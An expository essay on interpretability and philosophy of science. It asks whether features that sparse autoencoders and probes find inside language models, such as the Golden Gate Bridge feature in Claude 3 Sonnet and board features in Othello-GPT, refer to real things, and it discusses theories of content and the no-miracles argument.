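# Do the features found inside neural networks refer to real things?

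## What is being claimed when a feature is said to refer to something real?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and no programmer writes down what any of them stands for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out. They usually explain networks in terms of *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers treat as one unit of meaning and label with a concept, such as "sadness" or "deception". In a well-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized language model.

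That report can easily be read as announcing two discoveries, one about what is inside the model and one about how that connects to a structure in San Francisco. Evidence for the first may not be evidence for the second. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question, whether a theory's success is evidence that the unseen things it mentions exist.

### Activations, directions and superposition

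A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *activations*. A list of D numbers marks a point in a space of D dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed set of D weights, one for each activation. A direction's activity on a token is the sum of the token's activations, each multiplied by its weight.

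The simplest hope was that each neuron, a single number inside the network, would stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" image classifier of this sort, in which one neuron would respond only to red and another only to a left-facing curve. Most real neurons are less selective. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a typical one responded in several unrelated contexts.

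Researchers who look for features usually rely on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions, which need not line up with single neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the directions interfere, and activity along one shows up faintly along others.

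Three feature directions set 120 degrees apart on a flat surface (D = 2) are enough to show the trade-off. Activity of strength 1 along the first direction registers as −½ along each of the other two. If the network sets negative readings to zero, only the first feature remains. But when two of the three features are active together at strength 1, each registers as ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. The small test networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned to pack sparse features in this way.

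### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

If features lie in superposition, nobody can read them off neuron by neuron. Templeton and colleagues recovered candidate directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that they trained on the activations of the first. They took activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and rescaled them; call the list for one token **x**. The encoder turns **x** into an activity for each of F candidate features:

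$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The product measures how far **x** points along the encoder's direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ for feature *i*, the term $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from whichever features remain active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

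The constant **c** is the same for every token. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the original activation space, and this direction is what people usually have in mind when they speak of "the Golden Gate feature". Training adjusts all the weights and thresholds to make this loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

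The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so training favors solutions that account for each token with few features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match.

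Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Training rewards a sparse and accurate summary of the activations. No term in the loss concerns bridges, meaning, or what the later layers do with **x**. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for what they want, and that they have no clear "ground truth" to check a dictionary against.

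### Where the label comes from

Training produces a numbered direction, in this case 34M/31164353. To name the feature afterwards, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the ones at the top. For 34M/31164353, these include one about a traveller hoping to reach the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset and one comparing another bridge's colouring to the Golden Gate's.

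People cannot do all of this by hand for millions of features, so they give much of the work to another language model. In one test, Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of a feature from examples, then used it to predict the feature's activity on passages it had not been shown. A better explanation should lead to better predictions. In another test, Claude 3 Opus scored roughly 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate feature from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations all scored well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers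 tried.

This is good evidence that when the feature is strongly active, the bridge is under discussion. It is weaker evidence that the feature is strongly active whenever the bridge is under discussion. Templeton and colleagues say that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to its concept, partly because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. The word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" also strongly activates four other features: one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks like Machu Picchu. Perhaps the model represents the bridge with 34M/31164353 alone, or perhaps it represents the bridge with all five features and the label suits one of them best.

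### Vehicle and content

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "feature" itself. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) collected passages from influential interpretability papers in which the word's meaning shifts, sometimes within a few pages. In some passages a feature is a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction. In others it is something in the input that the network detects, such as fur or a dog's snout. Philosophers of mind call the internal thing that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

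In the Golden Gate case the vehicle is activity along one direction in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The content, if the label is right, is a suspension bridge in California. "Feature" will mean the vehicle from here on. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add a requirement that matters later: a vehicle must have the function of carrying its content, so that the content helps to make sense of what the vehicle does in the system. A mere correlation between a direction and a bridge would not be enough. (What settles that a vehicle has one content and not some neighbouring one is a further question, on which theories of content differ.)

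### Four claims about one bridge

Somebody who says that Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature might mean any or all of the following.

1. Claude 3 Sonnet computes with the feature. Later layers make use of activity along that direction.
2. The feature carries content. It represents something.
3. The content is something in the world.
4. The researchers' label, "the Golden Gate Bridge", names that content.

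Even the first claim goes beyond the lists of top passages because, as Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could respond to the same thing every time and still have no function. This is a real possibility, since the features that respond most are often not the ones that most affect the model's output. When the researchers gave the model a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. This is a single prompt, which they call somewhat cherry-picked, but one case is enough to show that strong activity doesn't guarantee a large effect. The main evidence that the model uses the Golden Gate feature comes from steering. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

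Even if the model does compute with the feature, the feature might represent nothing. In superposition, features interfere with one another, and a direction could do nothing except cancel the interference among its neighbours. If those neighbours had to do with San Francisco, the direction would be active on passages about the bridge, and the model would make more mistakes without it, but it would not represent the bridge. Nobody has suggested that 34M/31164353 works like this, and the steering result counts against it, but a list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly would not rule it out.

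A feature can also have content that corresponds to nothing in the world. When researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, one of the features that became active was for immaterial beings such as ghosts, souls and angels. This feature presumably has content in whatever sense the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, though on the usual view there are no ghosts. (If content is by definition external to the model, as Williams has it, the definition must include conditions that nothing meets.) We can be sure that the bridge exists only because we have ways of knowing about it other than the feature. If the bridge were a hoax, and every article, travel diary and photograph of it in the training data were fabricated, the data would still be the same. The trained network could then be identical, with the same feature active on the same passages, so no measurement inside it could distinguish the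 two situations.

Finally, the content may be real and the label wrong. 34M/31164353 might stand for San Francisco landmarks in general, with the bridge as the central case, which would explain why it is weakly active on the city's other sights. Templeton and colleagues list this kind of mislabelling as one of several possible explanations. Weak activity could also represent low confidence, or result from interference or flaws in the dictionary. Researchers did mislabel features in Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. They first assumed that its features would stand for a black or a white piece on a given square. Piece colour is a real fact about the board, but the features turned out to represent whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

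The later claims do not always imply the earlier ones, though. "Ghosts, souls, or angels" may be exactly the right label for a feature that represents things that do not exist. The fourth claim would then be true even though the third is false.

### Two things that could count as the theory

Arguments about scientific theories could apply here to either of two theories. The first is the network itself, treated as a theory of the world. It makes predictions, mainly about which token comes next, and its features serve as the theory's terms. If these terms refer, they refer to things like bridges and basketball players. The comparison is loose, since nobody proposed this theory and it contains no sentences that anyone could assert. The second is the researcher's interpretation, treated as a theory of the network. This comparison is closer, because Williams and colleagues describe interpretability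 as an attempt at something like the scientific method, with hypotheses to test and theories to refine. Its terms are expressions like "the Golden Gate feature", and if they refer, they refer to something inside Claude 3 Sonnet.

A researcher could interpret a network perfectly even if many of its features referred to nothing real, and a network could track the world very well even if every label people had given its features was wrong. The first of the four claims is part of the theory of the network. The third depends on how the network relates to the world, and the second and fourth are needed to connect a researcher's label to a real thing, such as a bridge.

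*Scientific Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) defines scientific realism as the view that we should believe in both the observable and the unobservable parts of the world that the sciences describe. A realist holds that successful theories are approximately true and that their central terms refer to real things, including things nobody can see.

Empiricists ask for less belief than realists do. In Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, the version most relevant here, accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe. Someone can use the rest of the theory without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives an early example of this disagreement. Bellarmine took Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument, while Galileo thought that the planets really do go round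 the sun.

The line between observable and unobservable is not obvious inside a network. Anthropic's researchers can print out every activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, but no printout shows whether a particular direction is a single unit and is about a bridge. A realist about the interpretation believes that it is. An empiricist can use the "bridge" label to predict which passages will activate the feature without taking a position on whether the interpretation is true.

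## What would make a feature refer to one thing rather than another?

A realist who believes that feature 34M/31164353 is about the Golden Gate Bridge needs a *theory of content*, which is an account of what makes this true. The theory has to explain why the feature refers to the bridge rather than to things that regularly appear with it, such as the words "Golden Gate" and the city of San Francisco. Most theories of content began as theories about minds and brains, but they can be applied to neural networks fairly easily.

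### Correlation and the disjunction problem

The simplest proposal starts from correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together, whether or not anyone reads the rings. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of this natural information, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls his work the most sustained attempt to do so. On an informational theory, the feature represents the bridge because it is active when the bridge is under discussion.

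A feature that correlates with one thing also correlates with others. Suppose cows usually trigger somebody's mental symbol for cows, but on dark nights a horse sometimes does too. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a cow. But if the symbol means whatever triggers it, it means "cow, or horse on a dark night", and the person made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. It arises because representations, unlike information, can be false, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out.

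For our feature there are at least three candidates: the bridge, the words "Golden Gate", and text about San Francisco.

The English words are the easiest to rule out, because the feature also responds in other languages, many of which translate or transliterate the name. The feature could still stand for the bridge's name in any language, but photographs activate it too. Someone could then argue that it stands for "the bridge's name in any language, or a picture of the bridge". No further text or picture could refute this, because the model receives only text and pictures.

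Anthropic's descriptions vary on this point. Templeton and colleagues list the feature as responding to "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", which are pieces of text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for a general audience, calls it "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", which is also distinct from the bridge itself.

The possibility that the feature refers to text about San Francisco is harder to dismiss. The bridge label fits the strongest activations, but most activations are not strong. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the researchers' own scoring method rates the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that each activation should count in proportion to its size, because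 removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. This reply seems reasonable, but it relies on what the model does with the feature, which a purely informational theory ignores.

Dretske's own solution was that whatever a symbol correlates with during a learning period fixes its content, and later departures count as errors. Critics objected that there is no principled way to say when learning ends. For a network there arguably is, because researchers stop training and freeze the weights. But the feature was presumably already weakly active on the city's other landmarks before training stopped, so on Dretske's account they would be part of its content.

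### Training as selection

A thermometer and a rock both vary with temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it. *Teleosemantic* theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, use this difference to explain error. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of representing, and it can misrepresent because it can fail at that function. In animals, the functions come from evolution. A state represents a particular thing because states like it helped the animal's ancestors deal with that thing.

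Neural networks have no evolutionary ancestors, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a state's function can have sources other than biological evolution, and that it also depends on the parts of the system that use the state. Training is the natural substitute for evolution. It adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, so a pattern of activity may exist because it helped with prediction.

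It isn't always clear which training counts towards a feature's function. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that developers first train a model on one objective and then tune it on others, and that learning from examples within a prompt might count as well. Sparse autoencoders add another complication, because the dictionary that contains 34M/31164353 came from a separate training run, which rewarded sparse reconstruction. If the direction has a function, it must have acquired that function in Claude 3 Sonnet's training, and its usefulness to the autoencoder doesn't show that this happened.

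A teleosemantic theory deals better with weak activations. If they contribute little to prediction, they can be side effects, like the noise a heart makes while pumping blood. The theory has more trouble determining whether the feature refers to the bridge or to text that mentions it. Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, the frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Evolution would have favoured the frog's visual system whether it represents flies, food, or small dark moving things.

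Training scored Claude 3 Sonnet on text, so reading the feature as "the text mentions the bridge" is enough to explain why it helped. But travel diaries and engineering articles agree about the bridge's colour and location because their writers were describing the same object, which further explains why one direction for all of them was useful. This explanation is attractive, but the theory needs a rule for how far back to look for the content along the chain from the text through its writers to the bridge. If the bridge were a hoax, the common source would be the hoaxers' story, and an identical network would have different content. Teleosemanticists can accept this because they hold that content depends on history.

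### Structural match

Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories based on structural correspondence. A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between buildings. On this view, a feature would get its content from its position among other features.

Templeton and colleagues found that features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The layout matches the relatedness of topics better than it matches geography, since Solano County is near San Francisco. It also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest has one "San Francisco" feature, the next has two and the largest has eleven.

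Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked directly for a match between activations and geography. They gave language models place names and trained linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of activations, to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates, using names of historical figures and titles of works. The probes also worked on names they had not been trained on. *MetaOthello* (2026) treats these results as comparable to the evidence from networks that track the state of a board game.

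The probes show that the coordinates can be recovered from the activations. But the researchers supplied the true coordinates, and people tend to write about neighbouring places together, so a map of the world and a map of how people write about it will be much alike. The two maps would differ where the texts are wrong. If most writers put a town in the wrong place and the model follows them, it may be misrepresenting the town or accurately representing what people write. We can't tell which from a structural match with both maps.

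Structural correspondences are also easy to find, because with enough elements, some way of pairing them up will usually produce a match. Structural theorists therefore tend to require that the system use the correspondence, which brings back questions about function.

### Three tests for representation

Harding takes three conditions that philosophers widely endorse and turns each into an experiment, without choosing among these theories. Let *h* be a pattern of activations over the inputs to some task, and *Z* a property of those inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

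**Information.** The pattern must carry information about *Z*. The usual measure is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains once the activations are known. To test this, researchers train a probe to predict *Z* from *h* and try it on new inputs. The probe's expected loss is never lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, so a low enough loss guarantees that the information is there.

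**Use.** The system must use the information about *Z* to perform its task. To test this, researchers alter an activation so that probes give less certain readings for *Z* but roughly the same readings for every other property. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information.

It must be possible for the pattern to **misrepresent** *Z*. To test this, researchers take an input that the system handles badly and alter the activation so that the probes' readings move towards the true value of *Z*, leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, the activation was misrepresenting *Z*. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

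*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the misrepresentation test, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects to tying the tests to a particular task, because that makes what researchers learn about a representation less general.

Nobody seems to have put the bridge feature through all three tests, but an experiment on another feature suggests what the last one might involve. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for functions that add numbers and forced it to five times its maximum while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum. This is Harding's test in reverse, since the researchers introduced the error, but there is still a clear sense in which the model got the code wrong.

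Even if the bridge feature passed all three tests, it might still be unclear what it refers to. The tests work by changing one property and holding the others fixed, which is hard when properties occur together. Harding accepts that if researchers cannot alter the information about *Z* without altering the information about *Y*, there may be no fact about which one the pattern represents. Text about San Francisco that never mentions the bridge would help to separate the city from the bridge, but it is harder to see what would separate the bridge from mentions of it.

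The probes may also measure the wrong thing. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) prove that a probe is likely to rely on features other than its target concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. One common way of removing a property is to train a linear probe for it, delete the directions that the probe uses, and repeat. Harding objects that this can also disturb other properties, because their directions overlap, and that some overlap is inevitable when there are more properties than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, large networks normally do represent more properties than they have dimensions. Researchers can look for interventions that disturb other properties less, but they shouldn't expect to avoid the problem completely.

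A more basic limit is that *Z* is a property of the input. A successful test would justify saying that the feature represents the text's mention of the bridge, but something else would have to connect that mention to the bridge itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network whose workings are fully known. One variable correlates perfectly with whether two faces show the same expression, assuming the network's inputs represent faces. If those inputs stood for shapes instead, the variable could pass the same tests and represent sameness of shape.

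Explaining a network may not require settling what its features refer to. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that talk of representation can help neuroscientists even without a definition of representation. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. Researchers understand one of its parts, a pin in a slot, by describing it in terms of irregularities in the moon's motion, whether or not the part "really" represents the moon. Similarly, the term "the Golden Gate feature" may help explain Claude 3 Sonnet whether or not the feature refers to the bridge. But someone who claims that it does refer to the bridge is asserting the relation that Richmond leaves undefined.

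### Othello-GPT

In one case, researchers could compare a network's internal states with a world they knew completely. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a GPT-style model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and a player who traps a line of opposing pieces between two of their own flips the trapped pieces to their own colour. The model never received a picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves.

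The researchers then trained probes to read the board position from the model's activations, classifying each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones. The researchers also altered the activations to represent a different position, and in certain situations the model's moves changed accordingly. The labels "black" and "white" had therefore passed the information test and something like the use test.

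*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes do work if they ask a different question, namely whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Some arithmetic makes the difference clear. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then the colour *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

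$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. A non-linear probe can multiply them, so the probe itself may have been computing the colour from a network that coded the squares in another way. With the new labels, the researchers could control the model's behaviour accurately by adding and subtracting vectors.

The old colour labels weren't exactly false, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert ownership to colour and back. For the same reason, an informational theory gives little basis for preferring one to the other. A theory based on function gives a better reason to prefer ownership. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that codes squares this way needs only one version of the rule. The original researchers chose the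 categories a person looking at the board would use, and a sufficiently powerful probe could have kept confirming that choice indefinitely.

The referent of "mine" also changes, from black pieces on one turn to white pieces on the next, much as the referent of "I" changes with the speaker.

Later work supports the claim that such models encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' board features to the board without supervision. It is less clear what sort of thing the board is, because a computer-generated game has no physical pieces and the rules define the position. *MetaOthello* varies the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different positions. "This square is mine" could then be correct under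 one set of rules and wrong under another. Researchers can work out the right answer in Othello because they know the rules, but they have no comparable set of right answers for the world that Claude 3 Sonnet's training data describes.

### Can text alone secure reference?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that training on text may be enough for a model's words to refer, even if the model has no other contact with the world. They start from the externalist tradition in philosophy of language, which holds that a word's reference depends on its history. Someone who has never seen the Golden Gate Bridge, and knows nothing about it except its name, can still ask where it is. The question is about the bridge because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to the bridge. The strings in a model's training data have histories of the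 same kind.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models*, reply that the argument works for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, and warn against generalising from it. Another worry is that models may lack the intentions that the chain requires. In Saul Kripke's account, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and Williams and colleagues describe it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions.

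In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly raises a related concern that training preserves the statistical structure of text but loses the links between particular statements and their evidence. This affects how far we should trust what a model says, but it doesn't seem to affect reference, since people often forget where they learned a fact and can still say what it is about.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about words, their argument doesn't directly cover features. People have passed on the name "Golden Gate Bridge" for decades, but not the feature 34M/31164353. Perhaps the feature inherits its reference from the words that activate it, since the history of those words helps to explain why training produced it. But the name strongly activates at least five features, and its history doesn't settle which of them, if any, refers to the bridge. We would still need a theory of content for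 features to settle that.

### Features without a human name

The candidates so far all have English names, but some useful features may not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained a new network on images they had altered very slightly to make another classifier give the wrong answer. An image might still look like a dog to a person, but the classifier would answer "cat", and the training set would label it "cat" too. Although these labels looked wrong to people, the new network classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance would allow. The alterations must have contained patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict what is in a photograph.

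Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this work among their evidence that networks rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. They also think interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. These claims are in some tension, but they are compatible if people can learn the new concepts.

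One can accept the experiment and still doubt that the patterns stand for anything in the scene. In his reply, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner asks whether the patterns are suitable objects for scientific study or artefacts of how deep networks process data. An artefact can be useful for prediction. Lens flare, for example, is evidence of a bright light near the camera's line of sight, but the bright spots are not objects in the scene. To decide what such a pattern represents, researchers would need to know both how it arises and how well it predicts.

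Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is cautious about saying that networks have concepts at all. Even on a modest account, having a concept of one colour requires concepts of a contrasting colour and of other properties, such as shapes, that can combine with either colour. Boge doubts that networks meet conditions like this because of the mistakes they typically make. He suggests that they have *functional concept proxies*, internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that concepts would not.

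Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people around him. Machine learning researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on something irrelevant and then fail on new data. Boge uses "Actually Smart Hans" for the opposite case, in which a network has a feature that tracks a pattern that holds up on new data, although no human has a concept for it. He thinks scientific prediction is a likely place for this to happen, and discusses AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 competition predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. The content of such a feature could be something in the world that no existing label names.

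The usual labelling methods would be poor at finding a feature that tracks something nobody has named. A language model given the passages that activate a feature writes an explanation in English whether or not English has the right word. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many of their features may represent something more specific than their visualizations show. An explanation may predict a feature's activity badly because the feature is a jumble or because it tracks something real but unnamed, and the score could be the same in both cases.

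## Does a network's predictive success show that its internals match the world?

Even when researchers have nothing like the Othello board to check a network's internals against, they can check whether its predictions come true. Scientific realists have long argued that predictive success is evidence for the theory that produced it.

In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of this argument, which philosophers call the *no-miracles argument*. Scientific theories often correctly predict things that nobody had observed when scientists proposed the theories. This would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong about the world, and we should prefer an explanation that needs no miracles. Putnam's explanation is that the theories of mature sciences are typically approximately true and that their terms typically refer to real things.

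Reference does not guarantee truth. People who classified whales as fish were referring to whales, although part of their theory of whales was false. It is harder to see how a theory could be approximately true if its central terms referred to nothing, so a realist who establishes truth usually gets reference as well. When we treat a network as the theory, approximate truth becomes something like an accurate internal picture of the world, and reference becomes the claim that a feature's content is something in the world. (Someone could also run the argument for a researcher's interpretation of the network.)

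Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, splits the inference from a theory's success to its truth into two steps. The first goes from success so far to *empirical adequacy*, meaning that the theory is right about everything observable. The second goes from empirical adequacy to truth. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricist and the realist both need the first step and disagree only about the second. Engineers take something like the first step whenever they trust a network on new data because it did well in tests. A claim that a network's internals match the world also needs the second step.

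### The base-rate fallacy

Howson (2013) objects in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* that the argument commits the *base-rate fallacy*. The usual illustration is a medical test that always detects a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease and someone picked at random tests positive, the chance that this person is ill is about 2%, because testing a thousand people produces about one true positive and fifty false ones. Dyck (2023) reports in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* that the most common estimate in psychological studies is 95%, which would be right only if half the population had the disease.

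To see the same mistake in the no-miracles argument, write *T* for "the theory is approximately true" and *S* for "the theory is predictively successful". The realist holds that $P(S\mid T)$, the probability of success if the theory is approximately true, is high, and that $P(S\mid \neg T)$, the probability of success if it is not, is low. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that a successful theory is approximately true:

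$$P(T\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S\mid T)\,P(T) + P(S\mid \neg T)\,(1-P(T))}$$

How probable the theory is after its success depends on $P(T)$, the probability that it was approximately true before we considered that success. The realist's two premises put no limit on $P(T)$. Suppose the probability of success is 0.9 if the theory is approximately true and 0.1 if it isn't. If $P(T)$ is 0.5, success raises it to 0.9, but if $P(T)$ is 0.01, success raises it only to about 0.08. Realists and anti-realists disagree about how likely our theories are to be true, so a realist who insists that $P(T)$ isn't so low is assuming the point in dispute.

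An argument from a single network's success has the same gap. Training could produce many different settings of the weights, and perhaps very few of them represent the world accurately. Without some idea of how many do, we can't infer from a network's good predictions that its internals probably match the world.

### Counting successes

Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends a repair by Dawid and Hartmann. Instead of starting from one successful theory, they start from the proportion of theories in a field that succeed when scientists test them. By the law of total probability,

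$$P(S) = P(S\mid T)\,P(T) + P(S\mid \neg T)\,(1-P(T))$$

and rearranging this gives

$$P(T) = \frac{P(S) - P(S\mid \neg T)}{P(S\mid T) - P(S\mid \neg T)}$$

The prior now follows from the realist's premises and the field's record. If we treat a new theory as a random pick from its field, we can use the field's success rate as an estimate of $P(S)$. Suppose that 30% of the theories succeed, and keep the likelihoods at 0.9 and 0.1. Then

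$$P(T) = \frac{0.3-0.1}{0.9-0.1} = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T\mid S) = \frac{0.9\times 0.25}{0.3} = 0.75$$

So a field in which most theories fail can still support realism about the ones that succeed, but the success rate has to be more than about twice the rate we would expect from false theories. If a sceptic accepts the two likelihoods but thinks the 30% was luck, scientists can test more theories to settle the disagreement, which they can't do when the argument is about a single theory.

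In *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, Boge (2018) doubts that we can learn much about a new theory from the record of other theories. Suppose a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well. Should we expect the same of a newcomer merely because she also talks about the weather? Nyström replies that we should if we know nothing else about her, and that anyone who thinks she is different has to explain how.

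Boge also points out that some fields contain successful theories that contradict one another. In nuclear physics, some successful models assume that certain interactions are strong, while others assume that they are negligible. Suppose the theories in a field fall into ten equally large groups, and theories from different groups cannot both be true. A theory picked at random then has at most a one in ten chance of being true. If true theories have a 0.9 chance of succeeding and false ones a 0.1 chance, we should expect at most 18% of the theories to succeed. If 30% do, one of the assumptions is wrong. Nyström accepts this arithmetic but notes that we could give up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. That would preserve the logic of the repaired argument but reject one of its premises.

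Most of the disagreement is therefore about $P(S\mid \neg T)$. Sprenger thinks about 1/4 is reasonable because false theories are so often useful (his examples include Newtonian mechanics and rational choice theory). Changing 0.1 to 0.25 in the worked example lowers the final probability from 0.75 to 0.23. The best-known reason to worry that this number might be high is Larry Laudan's list of past theories that succeeded although their central terms referred to nothing. For networks, the corresponding number is the probability that a network predicts well given that its internals don't match the world.

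### From theories to networks

In 2024 a group of philosophers argued that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for scientific theories should accept one for AI systems too. They kept the same formulas but replaced "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its task-related targets", and took the relevant field to be the predictive AI systems that scientists use. Because a network seems unlike a theory in several ways, they had to show that the differences don't matter.

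A network contains no sentences, so it is unclear what in it could be true. One answer is that truth is only one kind of accurate representation. A map can be accurate about the length of the Nile even though it isn't a sentence.

On some accounts of scientific representation, a model represents something only if a scientist intends it to, and a network has no intentions. The philosophers reply that a representation has to be about something, but that this doesn't have to come from anyone's intentions. Theories of how brain states come to be about things could also apply to a network's states, but they often leave it unclear what a state is about, as the bridge feature showed.

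Finally, the philosophers say that a network's success is evidence about everything it uses to get from inputs to outputs, even though nobody can point to a theory inside it. Successful predictions in ordinary science don't come from an isolated theory either. Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He used Newton's law of gravitation, an idealised model of the solar system, mathematical approximations, and the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets that is far from true in general. His success is evidence that this combination was fairly accurate as a whole.

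This reply makes the conclusion much less useful for questions about features. If success supports only overall accuracy, it doesn't support the accuracy of any particular part. The Titius–Bode law, for example, contributed to a success without being true. Someone who accepted the argument for Claude 3 Sonnet could conclude that the model represents a good deal of the world accurately, but not that the feature 34M/31164353 refers to the Golden Gate Bridge or to anything else.

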